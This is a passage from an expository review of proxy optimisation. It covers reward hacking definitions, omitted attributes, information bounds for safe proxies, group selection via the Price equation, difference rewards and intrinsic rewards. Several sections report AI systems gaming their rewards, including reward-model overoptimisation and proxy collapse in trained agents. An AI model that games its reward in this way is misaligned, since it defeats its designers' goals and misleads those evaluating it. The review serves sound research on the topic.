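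| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The opening example with two normal distributions is benign. The example with independent power-law error is strong by the first definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the second, because the expected target settles at its average rather than its minimum. The second definition seems more useful for deciding whether to keep selecting.

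Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form has a target with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the target is small. The expected target falls to zero as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the error's density falls as the inverse cube of its size, doubling the threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter, and if it falls as the inverse fifth power, to a sixteenth. But a lighter tail also means that fewer candidates pass a given threshold. In the limit, keeping the top fraction α leaves an expected target of about α whatever the shape of the tail, so a designer who keeps one candidate in 1,000 gets about 0.001.

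### Proxies that can never mislead

All of these results concern averages. A designer might want a stronger guarantee, that no improvement in the proxy can ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

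J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is *unhackable* if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may rank them equally.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. Counting clean rooms never reverses a ranking if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but it does if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two together.

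These guarantees no longer hold once the robot may act at random. Under the proxy for the attic and the bedroom, cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with 90% probability scores 0.9. The owner values these policies at 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse one higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, meaning that switching from some policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both. An agent can choose between these two at random at the start, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, so that both expected rewards rise steadily with λ. Any other policy π has the same expected proxy reward as the mixture with λ = α, and the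 same expected true reward as the mixture with λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

So if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is constant. This argument assumes that the agent can remember the coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents without memory. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. Limiting it to a finite list of policies does help, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. But an open-ended search keeps adding to its list, so a proxy that ranks the current candidates correctly may rank later ones in the wrong order.

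The definition is stricter than most designers need, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the opening example, the proxy ranks a quarter of all pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and selecting on it still works. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search on the proxy is unlikely to reach. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. If a proxy is hackable, harm is possible somewhere among the policies, but a designer can infer little from this about whether a particular search will lead there.

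### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The errors discussed so far exist before anyone selects. A search can also create errors by taking resources away from things the proxy doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with L attributes that people value, each with a minimum. The proxy depends on fewer than L of them, and resources are too limited to raise all L indefinitely.

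In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

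Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and might take the system through the best state, where the proxy is 10. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

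| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

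Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any chosen level. One is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other, which Neth calls Compactness, is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Compactness holds, for example, when costs and benefits add up separately across attributes, the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive level, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

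Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one respect. The loss follows only if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be. If the recommender had started with 3 of everything, maximising the proxy would still have left the total well short of 20, but it would have raised it from 12 to 14.1.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Passing the total through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 would leave the ranking of all states unchanged, and the search would neglect the same attributes, but the theorem would no longer apply.

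Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires every state with the highest true value to have at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The recommender that starts at 18 meets Actual Balance, because the other three attributes could add up to at most 17.3 without any community well-being. Unlike Compactness, Actual Balance depends only on how states rank from better to worse, not on the numbers assigned to them.

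Measuring and maximising the target directly would also be worth at most the gap between the highest possible value and the value at the proxy's maximum, which is 5.9 for the recommender. Neth's results apply in the long run. They don't establish how soon the loss begins, and a proxy could do a great deal of good before then.

### Replacing the proxy as the world changes

If selecting on a proxy helps at first, one remedy is to replace the proxy before it does harm. In the version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off.

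Without further assumptions, switching the system off immediately gives the best guarantee, because the system might destroy a large amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another. One way to get a better guarantee is to assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones it is told to raise. The person then computes each attribute's *sensitivity*, the extra value from raising it slightly divided by the extra resources this takes, and puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases the true value to the person.

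In the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. Once revenue and engagement rise above 5 and diversity and well-being fall below it, the order reverses and the proxy should change. The guarantee holds as long as the system changes slowly relative to the time between checks, and it ends when the sensitivities no longer determine which attributes belong in the proxy. A stricter procedure reaches the best state by repeatedly rewarding the most and the least sensitive attributes together while holding the others constant.

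Neth replies that people use proxies because they lack the measurements and knowledge this remedy requires. Someone who can measure any attribute when its turn comes, and knows how much each one contributes to the true value, could almost reward the target itself. Holding unmeasured attributes constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping if things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires only the ability to tell whether things are improving or getting worse, though it may produce no gain. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. A government that maximises economic growth may notice falling well-being only years afterwards, and then have to work out whether growth was the cause.

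### How much information a safe proxy needs

A better proxy contains more information about what people want, so one can ask how much is enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy maximises a proxy. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

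An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world to increase that reward, and the result will probably be terrible. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

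Their theorem sets a minimum number of bits of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. This minimum is a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. If the agent can reach only a few outcomes and the designer doesn't know which, the proxy has to rank safe outcomes correctly across a great many possibilities.

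In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0. For a chance q that an arbitrary outcome is safe and a required chance v of ending safely, the bound is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent should end safely half the time, and any given outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. The bracket is then about 4 bits, and the whole bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get figures too large to supply because they consider long and detailed outcomes, such as the entire future record of a software system. They suggest that specifying one such safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of these outcomes.

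These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem lets outcomes form groups with equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain huge because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems plausible for narrow groups, but in most environments a capable agent could probably reach at least one outcome in a group as broad as "the power stays on", so 1/p would be small.

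The theorem covers an agent of unlimited capability and does not give the level at which a particular proxy begins to fail. A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers limited agents. It concerns an agent that is penalised for departing from the best uninformed policies, with the departure measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If those policies are not all equally good in practice, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some strength of penalty give a better result than acting without information. The law does not identify the proxy or the strength. This kind of penalty also does not work for every proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi report an earlier proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low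 penalty and a low true reward.

### Overoptimisation in trained systems

Experiments with trained systems have shown the rise and fall that these models predict. Skalse and colleagues describe results from Ibarz et al. (2018) and Pan et al. (2022) in which proxy and true reward first rose together, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan's group wrote proxies by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Because the group designed these proxies to study failure, that fraction is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail.

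Language models are often trained against a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also observed overoptimisation with reward models, and Neth cites their curves as a more realistic case of the same pattern. One common response is early stopping, which ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum. This works only if someone can tell roughly where the true reward peaks, which is hard when it collapses suddenly and with little warning.

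### When a proxy is safe to push, and how hard

- **The candidates form a fixed, finite list, and the proxy never reverses the target's ranking.** Push as hard as you like. Check again whenever the list grows.
- **The error is independent of the target, and both are normal, or both follow power laws and the target has the thicker tail.** Search as widely as the budget allows, but expect the winner to be worth less than its score.
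- **The error is independent but has the heavier tail.** Select moderately, using √(1/ρ² − 1) as a rough lower limit on the fraction to keep. Going further wastes the gain, though the average result is no worse than a random draw.
- **Bad candidates may have unusually large errors.** A high overall correlation doesn't justify strict selection. Stay within the range of scores where someone has compared the proxy with the target.
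- **The proxy omits valued things that compete for the same resources.** Push only while the measured things bring more value per unit of resources than the omitted ones, then change the proxy. If the omitted things can be held constant, gains in a proxy that weights the measured things correctly are real.
- **A very capable agent will optimise a proxy that nobody can revise.** Limit the agent. Some limited amount of pressure may be useful, but no known formula gives that amount for a particular proxy.

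## When individual rewards and group success come apart

The statistical models of selection assumed that each candidate's true value was unaffected by the other candidates. In many open-ended systems, though, candidates affect one another, and one can raise its own score by lowering its neighbours' scores. A hen that pecks her cage mates may lay more eggs than they do, while the cage as a whole produces fewer. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers is using individual egg counts as a proxy for the cage's output, and may end up with cages that produce fewer eggs.

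The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, tracks such conflicts exactly. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, and can split that change into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them.

### Selection in one population

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the equation for a population of several types. Type n makes up a share x_n of the population, has trait value z_n, and leaves an average of f_n offspring per member. The population averages for offspring and trait value are f̄ and z̄.

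If offspring stayed the same type as their parents, type n would have the share x_n f_n / f̄ in the next generation. But offspring may differ from their parents, so let z′_n be the average trait among the offspring of type n. The new average is then Σ (x_n f_n / f̄) z′_n. Subtracting the old average, Σ x_n z_n, and rearranging gives

Δz̄ = Σ (x_n f_n / f̄ − x_n) z_n + Σ (x_n f_n / f̄)(z′_n − z_n)

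The first sum is the covariance of fitness and trait divided by average fitness, so a shorter form is

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E[f(z′ − z)]/f̄

The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

If z is the target and a breeder lets candidates reproduce according to their proxy scores, the first term is the progress selection makes on the target. The second term can undo this progress, for instance when most mutations lower z. The equation is an identity that holds for any population, and it doesn't explain why fitness and a trait vary together.

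In a simple example, cooperators make up a share p of a group. Each defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where 2p is the benefit everyone gets from the cooperators' help. Each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because it helps. In a population of 100 cooperators and 100 defectors, defectors leave 2 offspring each and cooperators leave 1.8. If z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.9 gives a change of −2.6 percentage points. If offspring copy their parents, the second term is zero, and cooperators fall from 50% to 47.4% of the population.

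Average fitness falls too, because the fitness of each type depends on the rest of the population. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which average fitness never falls, requires every type to keep the same fitness. In that case, with fitness itself as the trait, the Price equation reduces to Var(f)/f̄, which can't be negative. In the mixed population, this variance term would raise average fitness by about 0.005. But with fewer cooperators around, both types leave about 0.053 fewer offspring in the next generation, so the average drops from 1.90 to 1.85.

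### Selection between and within groups

Suppose the same 200 individuals form two groups of 100, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20, and the same rule applies within each group.

| | Group with 80 cooperators | Group with 20 cooperators | Both groups together | One mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | – | 2.0 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | – | 1.8 |
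| Cooperators' offspring | 192 | 24 | 216 | 180 |
| All offspring | 244 | 136 | 380 | 380 |
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperators after | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% | 47.4% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population, because the group with more cooperators grows much faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

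To split the change into two parts, treat each group as an individual. Let p_k be the share of cooperators in group k and W_k the average number of offspring per member. For groups of equal size, the Price equation then becomes

Δp̄ = Cov(W_k, p_k)/W̄ + E[W_k Δp_k]/W̄

The first term, which measures selection between groups, is 0.162/1.9, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. The second term averages the changes within groups, and each W_k Δp_k is itself a covariance of fitness and trait within one group. This term is −0.032/1.9, a loss of 1.7 points. The two terms add up to the overall gain of 6.8 points.

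The same algebra shows how different the groups must be. If V is the variance of p_k between groups, cooperators gain overall when

2V > 0.2 p̄(1 − p̄)

So at least a tenth of the total variance has to lie between groups. In the example, 36% does. If groups of n individuals are drawn at random, the expected share is 1/n, so cooperation would spread on average only in groups of fewer than 10.

The gain may also be temporary. If the two groups never mix, the overall share of cooperators reaches about 70% in the fifth generation and then falls, because by then nearly everyone belongs to the first group, where cooperators are still losing share to defectors. Selection between groups therefore needs a continuing supply of groups that differ.

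### Hens bred by the cage

Animal breeders can select individuals or whole groups. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorn chickens. He housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, so a hen gained no selective advantage over her cage mates by doing well at their expense. Annual mortality in these shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

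Housing families together probably helped, because a breeder who selects whole cages has more heritable variation to choose from when the cages hold relatives. About a quarter of the heritable variation lies between large families of half-sisters, compared with about 8% between random groups of 12 birds.

Better care over the years could also have lowered mortality. To allow for this, Muir kept an unselected control line, but he housed its birds singly, so the control could not detect an improvement in care that affected only crowded cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a second paper from the project, describes a more even comparison of behaviour, with the selected line, the control line and a commercial strain each kept in both single cages and cages of 12. All the birds had intact beaks, which makes pecking more dangerous. Muir's mortality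 figures are good evidence that the line adapted to shared cages. But he did not run a parallel line bred for individual output, so the figures don't measure how much worse ordinary selection would have done.

### Plants that reject their own pollen

Selection can also act between lineages over millions of years. Many plants in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, are self-incompatible, meaning they reject their own pollen. A mutant that accepts its own pollen can reproduce without a partner. All else equal, it also passes on more copies of its genes, because it supplies both sets of genes in its self-fertilized seeds and can still pollinate other plants. Species often lose self-incompatibility for such reasons.

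In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues asked how the trait has nevertheless survived in this family. They estimated speciation and extinction rates from the family's evolutionary tree and found that self-incompatible lineages had a higher net diversification rate (speciation minus extinction).

A simple model shows how this can preserve a trait that is never regained. Let self-incompatible lineages have a net diversification rate that is higher by d, and let them lose the trait at rate q. The share x of lineages that have the trait then changes at the rate

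dx/dt = d·x(1 − x) − q·x

This has the same form as the Price equation: the first term is selection between lineages, and the second is loss within them. The share settles at 1 − q/d. If d is 0.2 and q is 0.1 per million years, half of the lineages remain self-incompatible, even though the trait keeps disappearing from individual lineages. If q exceeded d, the trait would die out.

Estimates from evolutionary trees can mislead because an unmeasured trait may have caused the difference. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, re-examined the question using data on 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species. They fitted 29 models, some with a hidden factor that could also affect diversification, and compared them using the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, a ratio of how well two models predict the data.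 They counted a value above 10 as strong evidence.

A model with only a hidden factor fit the data better than one with only breeding system, by about 41 on this scale. Including both improved the fit by another 20. Self-incompatible lineages kept a clear advantage in one state of the hidden factor, but a smaller one in the other. The original result therefore holds, but breeding system is only part of the explanation.

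Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues also considered ploidy, the number of chromosome sets a plant has. Plants with two sets seemed to diversify faster than plants with more, but the difference came mainly from the two-set plants that were self-incompatible. An analyst who measured only ploidy would have attributed the faster diversification to the wrong trait.

Studies of other plants offer some support. Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues cite similar findings in the primrose and evening primrose families, and Ferrer and Good (2012), in *Self-sterility in flowering plants*, compared whole families and concluded that preventing self-fertilisation raises diversification. All of this evidence is correlational, because researchers can't rerun a plant family's evolution without the trait. Harris proposes a related lineage measure for AI programs that design their successors, based on the success of a program's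 descendants.

### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued about group selection since the 1960s, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. John Maynard Smith and George Williams replied that individuals who bred freely would usually take over a group before it died out, and that benefits to individuals and their relatives explained most of the supposed examples. Later arguments have often been about how to describe the process, with both sides accepting the same arithmetic. The condition above for cooperation to spread has the same form as Hamilton's rule in kin selection theory, which says that helping spreads if its benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds its cost. Muir's cages held families, so one can describe his result as group selection or as kin selection. The dispute continued in 2010, when Martin Nowak,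 Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked the usefulness of kin selection theory, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply defending it.

A positive between-group term also doesn't prove that belonging to a good group helps. If a gene doubled its carriers' offspring regardless of who else was in their group, a group with 80 carriers would outgrow one with 20, and the term would be positive even though nobody affected anyone else. Testing for such a benefit requires comparing individuals of the same type in different groups. In the example with cooperators, defectors leave 2.6 offspring in one group and 1.4 in the other, so the group clearly matters.

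### Adaptation that drives a population extinct

Without selection between groups, nothing in the Price equation stops a trait from spreading until it destroys the population. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide or self-extinction. Trees that compete for light provide a simple model. A tree of height x, among neighbours of average height m, leaves

1.5 + 0.2(x − m) − 0.1x

offspring. Each extra metre gains the tree 0.2 offspring by shading its neighbours and costs 0.1 in wood, so taller trees always do better than the trees around them. But if all the trees grow taller together, nobody gains any light and everyone pays the cost. In a forest of uniform height x, each tree leaves 1.5 − 0.1x offspring. At 5 metres the trees just replace themselves, and at 6 metres they leave 0.9 each. A forest of 10,000 trees would then be gone in fewer than 90 generations, and selection would favour greater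 height throughout the decline.

In a more realistic version, the forest may avoid extinction. As it thins out, trees shade one another less, and growing an extra metre may do a tree more harm than good. If so, shorter trees take over and the forest recovers. A population drives itself extinct only if the harmful trait stays advantageous to individuals until the population is too small to recover.

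Some parasites that live inside cells nearly meet this condition. John and colleagues mention *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that threatens some butterfly populations by altering their sex ratios. Only mothers pass it on, so a strain that increases the proportion of infected daughters can spread while males become scarce. They also cite the ornithologist Richard Prum, who describes how female birds' preferences produce ornaments so extravagant that they may raise the risk of extinction. In both cases, there is better evidence of danger to the population than of any extinction caused this way.

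Designers of artificial systems can face the same problem when agents gain by competing for a resource they all depend on. The score that determines which agents reproduce only measures how well they do against their rivals, so it can keep rewarding a strategy while the whole population declines. Designers would see this decline if they also tracked the population's total output.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

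Engineers can write the rewards themselves, so they don't have to accept a conflict between individual and group. In the group of 100 described earlier, a cooperator who switches to defection gains 0.2 by no longer cooperating but loses 0.02 because there is one fewer cooperator, for a net gain of 0.18. The other 99 members each lose 0.02, or 1.98 between them, so the group's total falls by 1.8.

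Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a reward that removes this conflict. It pays each agent the difference between the group's performance with the agent and its performance without it:

D_i = G(a) − G(a with agent i removed)

Here a is the list of all agents' actions and G is the group's performance. Instead of removing the agent, one can replace its action with a fixed default.

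The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if only agent i changes its action, D_i changes by exactly as much as G. Any such change that raises the agent's own reward therefore raises the group's result equally. With defection as the default, a cooperator in the example earns 1.8 and a defector earns nothing.

Giving every agent the whole of G as its reward would also align their interests, but learning would be very slow. If the other 99 agents choose at random, the group's total has a standard deviation of about 9, while one agent's choice changes it by only 1.8. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times to distinguish the benefit of cooperating clearly from the noise. It could learn this from one trial of each action under the difference reward, because the effects of the other agents cancel. Wolpert and Tumer therefore wanted rewards that agree with the group's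 goal and are easy for an individual agent to learn from.

The guarantee holds when one agent changes at a time, but it may fail when all agents learn at once. Suppose ten drivers can each take a motorway that always takes 10 minutes or a short road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. The total travel time is lowest, at 75 minutes, when five take each route. If all ten start on the motorway, each driver's difference reward is higher on the short road, because one driver moving there would cut the total by 9 minutes. If all ten move, the total is 100 minutes again. Each driver on the short road now adds 19 minutes to the total, compared with 10 on the motorway, so all ten may move back. Letting only a few drivers reconsider at a time would solve this.

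A group can also get stuck when an improvement requires several agents to change together. If lifting a box takes two robots and neither is lifting, a robot that tries alone makes no difference and gets no reward. Both could settle into doing nothing, even though each would receive a reward equal to the box's full value if they lifted it together. Those rewards add up to twice the box's value, which hardly matters in a simulation but would matter if they were paid in money.

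Calculating the reward also requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can often work this out, but a farmer can't observe the same cage on the same day with and without a particular hen. In an open-ended system, an agent's contribution may only become clear much later, when others build on something it found. The method assumes, too, that G is the right measure. If G is a proxy, difference rewards make each agent better at raising the proxy, including in ways that harm the target.

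### Proxies inside other proxies

Organisations and organisms have many levels, and the proxy at one level often becomes the goal of the level below. John and colleagues describe a company that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. An employee who makes 100 short calls and sells to 1% of customers gets one sale, while a colleague who makes 40 longer calls and sells to 10% gets four. The first employee still ranks higher on the department's proxy.

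John and colleagues argue that competition at the top level can limit such failures at the levels below, an effect they call a *proxy cascade*. If useless calls cost the company enough, it goes bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to correct the department's measures. The department in turn has a reason to correct the measures it applies to its staff. This pressure from above counteracts the pressure at each level to game its proxy, but doesn't remove it.

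The Price equation suggests that a market can discipline companies only if they differ and the worse ones lose ground before bad practice spreads to all of them. The equation's between-group term is zero if there is only one group or if all the groups are alike. John and colleagues likewise expect failures to last longer where the people who set the proxies face few constraints, as in some public institutions. Even an effective cascade only brings the lower levels into line with the top one, so a market that selects companies for profit won't correct harms that don't reduce profit.

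Higher levels of a system can also exploit proxy failures at lower levels, which John and colleagues call *proxy appropriation*. Their main example is aspartame. The sense of sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy in food, and aspartame triggers it about 200 times as strongly as ordinary sugar. The proxy fails, but the failure is useful to people who want sweetness without the calories. Whether appropriation is good depends on whose goal prevails, since food companies can also use it to profit from habits that harm their customers.

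When neither side controls the other, they may enter an arms race that John and colleagues call the *proxy treadmill*. Agents find an easier way to produce the proxy, the regulator requires more of it or adds a new requirement, and agents look for a way around that. In early pregnancy, for example, a mother's body once used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and the amounts that embryos produce and mothers require have since increased enormously. The structure of the embryos' hormone also changed so that it lasts longer in the mother's blood.

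Agents can do well on a proxy measure by neglecting what it leaves out. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to claim one. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is only a proxy for health, so a weak infant that puts its resources into strong forelimbs may beat a healthier one that develops more evenly.

A regulator that leaves the treadmill while others stay on it may end up worse off. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy. John and colleagues think treadmills help explain why biological and social systems grow more complex. If so, someone who judges an open-ended system by its novelty or complexity may be rewarding an arms race that brings no progress toward the target.

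Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that this account is not fully general and that a proxy can count as a failure or a success depending on how wide a view one takes. For example, a peahen that prefers long tails may have less healthy sons, but if other peahens share her preference, those sons may give her more grandchildren. Tail length can therefore be a good proxy for the number of grandchildren even when it is a poor proxy for health.

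John and colleagues partly accept this point, since they say that any claim of failure has to name the goal and the level it refers to. But the objection is also that their account can explain any outcome. If a failure disappears, they can say a higher level corrected it, and if it persists, they can attribute it to weak pressure from above or to a higher level that benefits from it. The account therefore can't predict which will happen unless someone specifies the goals and the strength of the pressures beforehand. They acknowledge that it is unclear what a formal model of their general mechanism would look like.

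Another problem with the cascade is that a higher level can work as described and still act too late to help anyone alive now. George Ainslie, in a commentary published with the paper by John and colleagues, points out that natural selection may slowly be correcting people's attraction to addictive drugs, for example by favouring a gene that makes alcohol less appealing in some populations. This correction takes generations, and until then people choose by the rewards they experience.

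## Rewards that deliberately differ from the goal

An agent that learns slowly, plans badly or sees little of its surroundings may get closer to its designer's goal if it learns from a reward that differs from that goal, although rewarding the goal itself is simplest. For example, a bird that values only eating has no guide to where food might be. It may eat more if it also likes to look in places it hasn't visited for a while.

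### Judging a reward by what the learner achieves

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. The designer has a measure of success, F, which scores an agent's whole life. For each candidate reward r, the designer lets the agent A learn from r in an environment E, drawn at random from a distribution P, and scores the resulting life history h. The *optimal reward* is the one with the highest expected score:

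r* = arg max_r E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [F(h)]

The agent learns to maximise r and doesn't need access to F. If the candidates include a direct translation of F into a reward, r* scores at least as high as that translation and may score higher. The best reward depends on the learner as well as the environments.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal. The animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no points, but the animal couldn't eat when it was thirsty.

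The best reward gave the animal −0.05 for each step on which it was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 if it was only hungry. Every reward that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. With some rewards, the animal drank so much that it was rarely thirsty, but it didn't eat often enough.

The need for water was the same in every environment, so it could go into the reward. The corners that held food and water varied, and each animal had to learn them during its life.

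### Limited memory, planning and lifetime

In a later experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and can't remember which corridors it has checked.

| What the bird learns from | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
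| A reward for eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| The best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for eating does worse than a random one because it wrongly assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant. After finding a worm in one corridor, it expects to find food there again, so it gets stuck and stops exploring.

The best reward adds a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action immediately earns a bonus of 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The search gave this bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The bird's model is still wrong, but the bonus keeps the bird moving through the corridors systematically.

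*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compares this bird with one that remembers which corridors it has checked. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step, and the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 0.075, about 65% as many. The higher rate is about the most any bird could achieve. Going from one corridor's end to the next takes five moves, or six between the two outer corridors, and eating takes one more step. The best order of visits therefore averages 8.67 steps per worm, or 0.115 worms per step.

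Sorg and colleagues also limited how far ahead a bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. A bird that plans only three steps ahead gets no guidance from a reward for eating when the worm is six steps away. The exploration bonus helped birds that planned an intermediate number of steps ahead, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan. Once the bird planned at least eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward beat the designer's.

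A short life can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues put agents in a world with two boxes that stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward made hunger less unpleasant just after the agent opened a box, so agents practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat and could collect food as soon as it appeared. Agents with a reward based only on eating still had to learn that boxes could contain food.

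Even adding a constant to a reward can help a learner with limited time. In the experiment with food and water, a reward of zero for hunger worked very poorly, while a small penalty worked better. Singh and colleagues suggest that the penalty encouraged exploration. The agent's initial estimates were close to zero, so untried actions looked better than those that had already led to a penalty. With unlimited time, the constant would not have changed the best behaviour.

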